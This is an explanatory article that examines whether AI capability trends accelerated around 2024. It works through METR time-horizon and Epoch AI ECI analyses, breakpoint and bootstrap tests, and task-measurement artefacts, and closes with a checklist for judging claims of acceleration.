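The first sign of acceleration was a single model, o3. Kwa and colleagues found that its horizon of about 110 minutes was above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006). If the old trend still held, a model would land that far from the line only about six times in a thousand. The result held when they gave models partial credit for partly solved tasks.

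One high point can't show that the slope has changed, because a one-off jump would look the same. The p-value is also valid only if the researchers chose the model before seeing its result. If they had tested whichever of their 12 frontier models was furthest from the line, the chance of a result this extreme would have been about 7% (1 − 0.994^12). Kwa and colleagues concluded only that the trend might be faster, and had little confidence in a line fitted to the seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025.

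A short period makes the slope much less certain. Suppose that horizons really double every 7 months and that models typically land 0.5 doublings (a factor of 1.4) above or below the trend line. Seven models spread evenly over 15 months would give a fitted doubling time between 4.6 and 14.5 months in 95% of cases. If models with the same spacing covered six years, the range would be 6.6 to 7.4 months.

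Chance can make a growth estimate from a short period too slow or too fast, but surprisingly fast estimates attract more attention. This bias toward fast estimates is worse if the analyst chooses the starting date after seeing the data, e.g. just after a stall. METR's estimated doubling time gets shorter each time the starting date moves later, from 2019 to 2023 and then to 2024. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but a stall in 2023 followed by a catch-up could too.

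### Looking for a breakpoint

For its December 2025 breakpoint test, Epoch AI took 149 models released since December 2021 and kept the 17 that had set an ECI record. It fitted two straight lines meeting at each of 5,000 possible dates and chose the date that gave the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 ECI points a year before it and 15.5 after it.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using two standard scores that penalize extra parameters:

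AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted line accounts for the data. Lower scores are better.

| Fit | Free parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The differences correspond to odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend under AIC, and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. These odds are probably somewhat too high, because both scores count the break date as one ordinary parameter even though searching through thousands of dates gives the bent line many chances to fit noise.

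Epoch AI also checked the result by resampling. It first drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 records, allowing repeats, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This check treats the list of record-setting models as fixed.

A second check, a bootstrap of the full dataset, allows the list of record-setting models to change. For each bootstrap sample, Epoch AI drew at random from all the models, again allowing repeats, identified the record-setting models in the sample, and refitted the two lines. Any given model is missing from about 37% of the samples. When the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (which scored 125.8) is missing, the weaker June version (121.9) can become a record-setting model.

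The bootstrap gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and an interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. Unlike METR's own intervals, these allow for the fragility of individual records. They can't account for models that Epoch AI never scored, or for faults in the index itself.

Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, but the date is uncertain. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. The reanalysis that repeatedly dropped a random 20% of METR's record-setting models usually found an earlier date. Half of its breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, and the middle 90% ranged from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024.

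### Predicting later models

A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so in its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted data it had held back. Three of the curves use straight lines: a single line, a line with a possible breakpoint, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The other five curves steepen smoothly, and the fastest of them reaches infinity at a finite date.

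Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and used it to predict later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve, and repeated the process. Its main measure was the typical prediction error over the next six months. For fits to individual releases, it calculated errors both per release and from daily values to check whether periods with many releases were dominating the result.

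It applied the test to four measures: the ECI, METR's Time Horizon 1.1, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and this held for record-setting models, named releases and both daily series. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

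WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused recent training on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three positive results are not fully independent, because all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. In those fields, computers can check answers automatically and developers have deliberately trained their models to improve. The results are therefore better evidence of faster progress in those fields than in general.

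The test also leaves the size and shape of the acceleration uncertain. Epoch AI removed observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily series, to see whether a different curve would rank first. For each measure, several of the steepening curves did about as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

### Reasoning models and the date of the change

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the comparison for the ECI. It fitted one line to 13 reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models, each of which had set a record within its own group. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

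Progress among reasoning models has been roughly linear since the first ones appeared in September 2024. For example, the record in the same data rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, but starting from GPT-3.5 would make little difference. The rise from GPT-3.5's December 2025 score to that of GPT-4.5, the last model on the line, is 6.4 points a year.

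A bigger weakness is that the comparison is mostly between earlier and later models. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the two groups' trend lines overlap for less than six months. Developers also began using more computing power to answer questions and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the data can't separate these causes.

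Reasoning models could still be the cause of the breakpoints in spring 2024, because a breakpoint in April is compatible with a change in September, when the first of these models appeared. A breakpoint test with joined lines can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the test tends to place the bend before the jump. In Epoch AI's fit, for example, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models.

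*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzes Time Horizon 1.1 and finds that four curves fit about equally well: a straight line, two that allow growth to speed up, and one that levels off. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate of 131 days.

The curves differed much more in their forecasts. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic curve in November 2027. When Moss added the older models, the trend showed a visible bend that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The evidence that the trend changed between the older and newer models is therefore stronger than the evidence that progress has kept accelerating since.

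### Could the tasks explain the acceleration?

The trend accelerated with both of METR's task suites, but the size of the acceleration depends on the suite. The growth rate since 2023 was 19% above the long-run rate with the original suite and 50% above with the new one, Time Horizon 1.1. For models since 2024, it was 80% above with the original suite and 120% above with the new one. To make the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

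Errors in the lengths of long tasks could also distort the recent trend. METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR (2026) stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths. But it also cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who warns that consistent errors in these lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

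Suppose such errors doubled the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 but left that of Claude 3 Opus unchanged. These models came out 630 days apart, so correcting them would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to 104 days. The long-run doubling time would rise by less than 10%.

Kwa and colleagues found a larger distortion when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with estimated human completion times. The doubling time was about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. The human time estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which probably lowered the weaker models' time horizons and made the fitted trend too steep.

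METR examined other modelling choices in March 2026, and most of them lowered the horizons of recent models. For Claude Opus 4.6, other reasonable success curves cut the horizon by up to 35%. Using only private tasks, which developers are less likely to have trained on, cut it by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. METR also estimated that random errors in task lengths had raised the horizon, but by a very uncertain amount.

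These corrections reduce the recent growth rate, but it remains above the long-run rate. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 138 days. METR's lowest combined estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, which uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in task length, is 5 hours 9 minutes. As an illustration, using this estimate and leaving GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes lengthens the doubling time to 164 days, still shorter than the long-run 196 days. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices.

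Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, criticises the realism of METR's tasks and raises more serious objections to HCAST, which supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks. Unrealistic tasks make the doubling time less informative about ordinary software work, but they change the slope only if models improve at a different rate on realistic ones. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of real work, than on cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

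### Tasks that are equally hard for AI

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, whereas METR used a straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time. On this curve, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Their method predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures they used.

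The flat section of the curve could make progress in 2024 look faster than it was, because a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 2 to 30 minutes. In METR's original data, the record rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 29.6 minutes in October 2024, so most of that year's progress fell within this range. Nguyen and Fithian don't draw this inference about 2024.

However, another of their results suggests the effect on METR's published trend is small. They estimated each model's underlying ability separately from its time horizon, and the rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed out most of the rapid rise that the flat section would otherwise cause. The bend in METR's data is therefore unlikely to come mainly from tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

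### A possible artefact in both indices

A shared measurement problem could explain why the ECI and METR's time horizons both appear to rise faster from 2024. A critic points out that each combines easier, older tests with harder ones that may separate models more sharply. If measurement of the best models shifted from the older tests to the harder ones in 2024, steady progress could look like acceleration.

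METR's suite combines one-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds with tasks that take a minute or more. Success on a long task usually requires many correct steps, so a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the success rate. For example, if a task has ten steps, raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the one-step tasks and the longer ones.

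In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones on average. Epoch AI estimates this sharpness for each benchmark, so the difference alone shouldn't steepen the trend. But this correction works properly only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve and the benchmarks keep measuring the same ability. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have shifted towards the strengths of reasoning models.

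Crossing the boundary between the two sets of tasks can't easily explain why the doubling time in METR's data is shorter since 2024 than since 2023. GPT-4's horizon was already several minutes in March 2023, well past that boundary.

The artefact is still possible, so agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. A better test would give models from well before and well after 2024 the same set of tasks, hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for the oldest. WeirdML V2 is the closest of Epoch AI's four measures to such a test, but it has too little early data to settle the question.

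### Checking a claim of acceleration

A reader can check the following points:

- **Starting date:** Did the analyst choose it before seeing the results, or show how the estimate changes with other dates?
- **Comparison with a straight line:** Does the bent line still win after a penalty for its extra parameters, and does it predict later models better?
- **Choice of models:** Does the result hold for record-setting models, for named releases and for evenly spaced data? Does the interval allow the list of record-setting models to change?
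- **Tasks:** Did models from before and after the change attempt the same tasks, and did people actually complete the long ones?
- **Other measures:** Does the change appear on tests that don't share the same kinds of task?
- **Size and date:** Does the analyst give a range for both the speed-up and the breakpoint?
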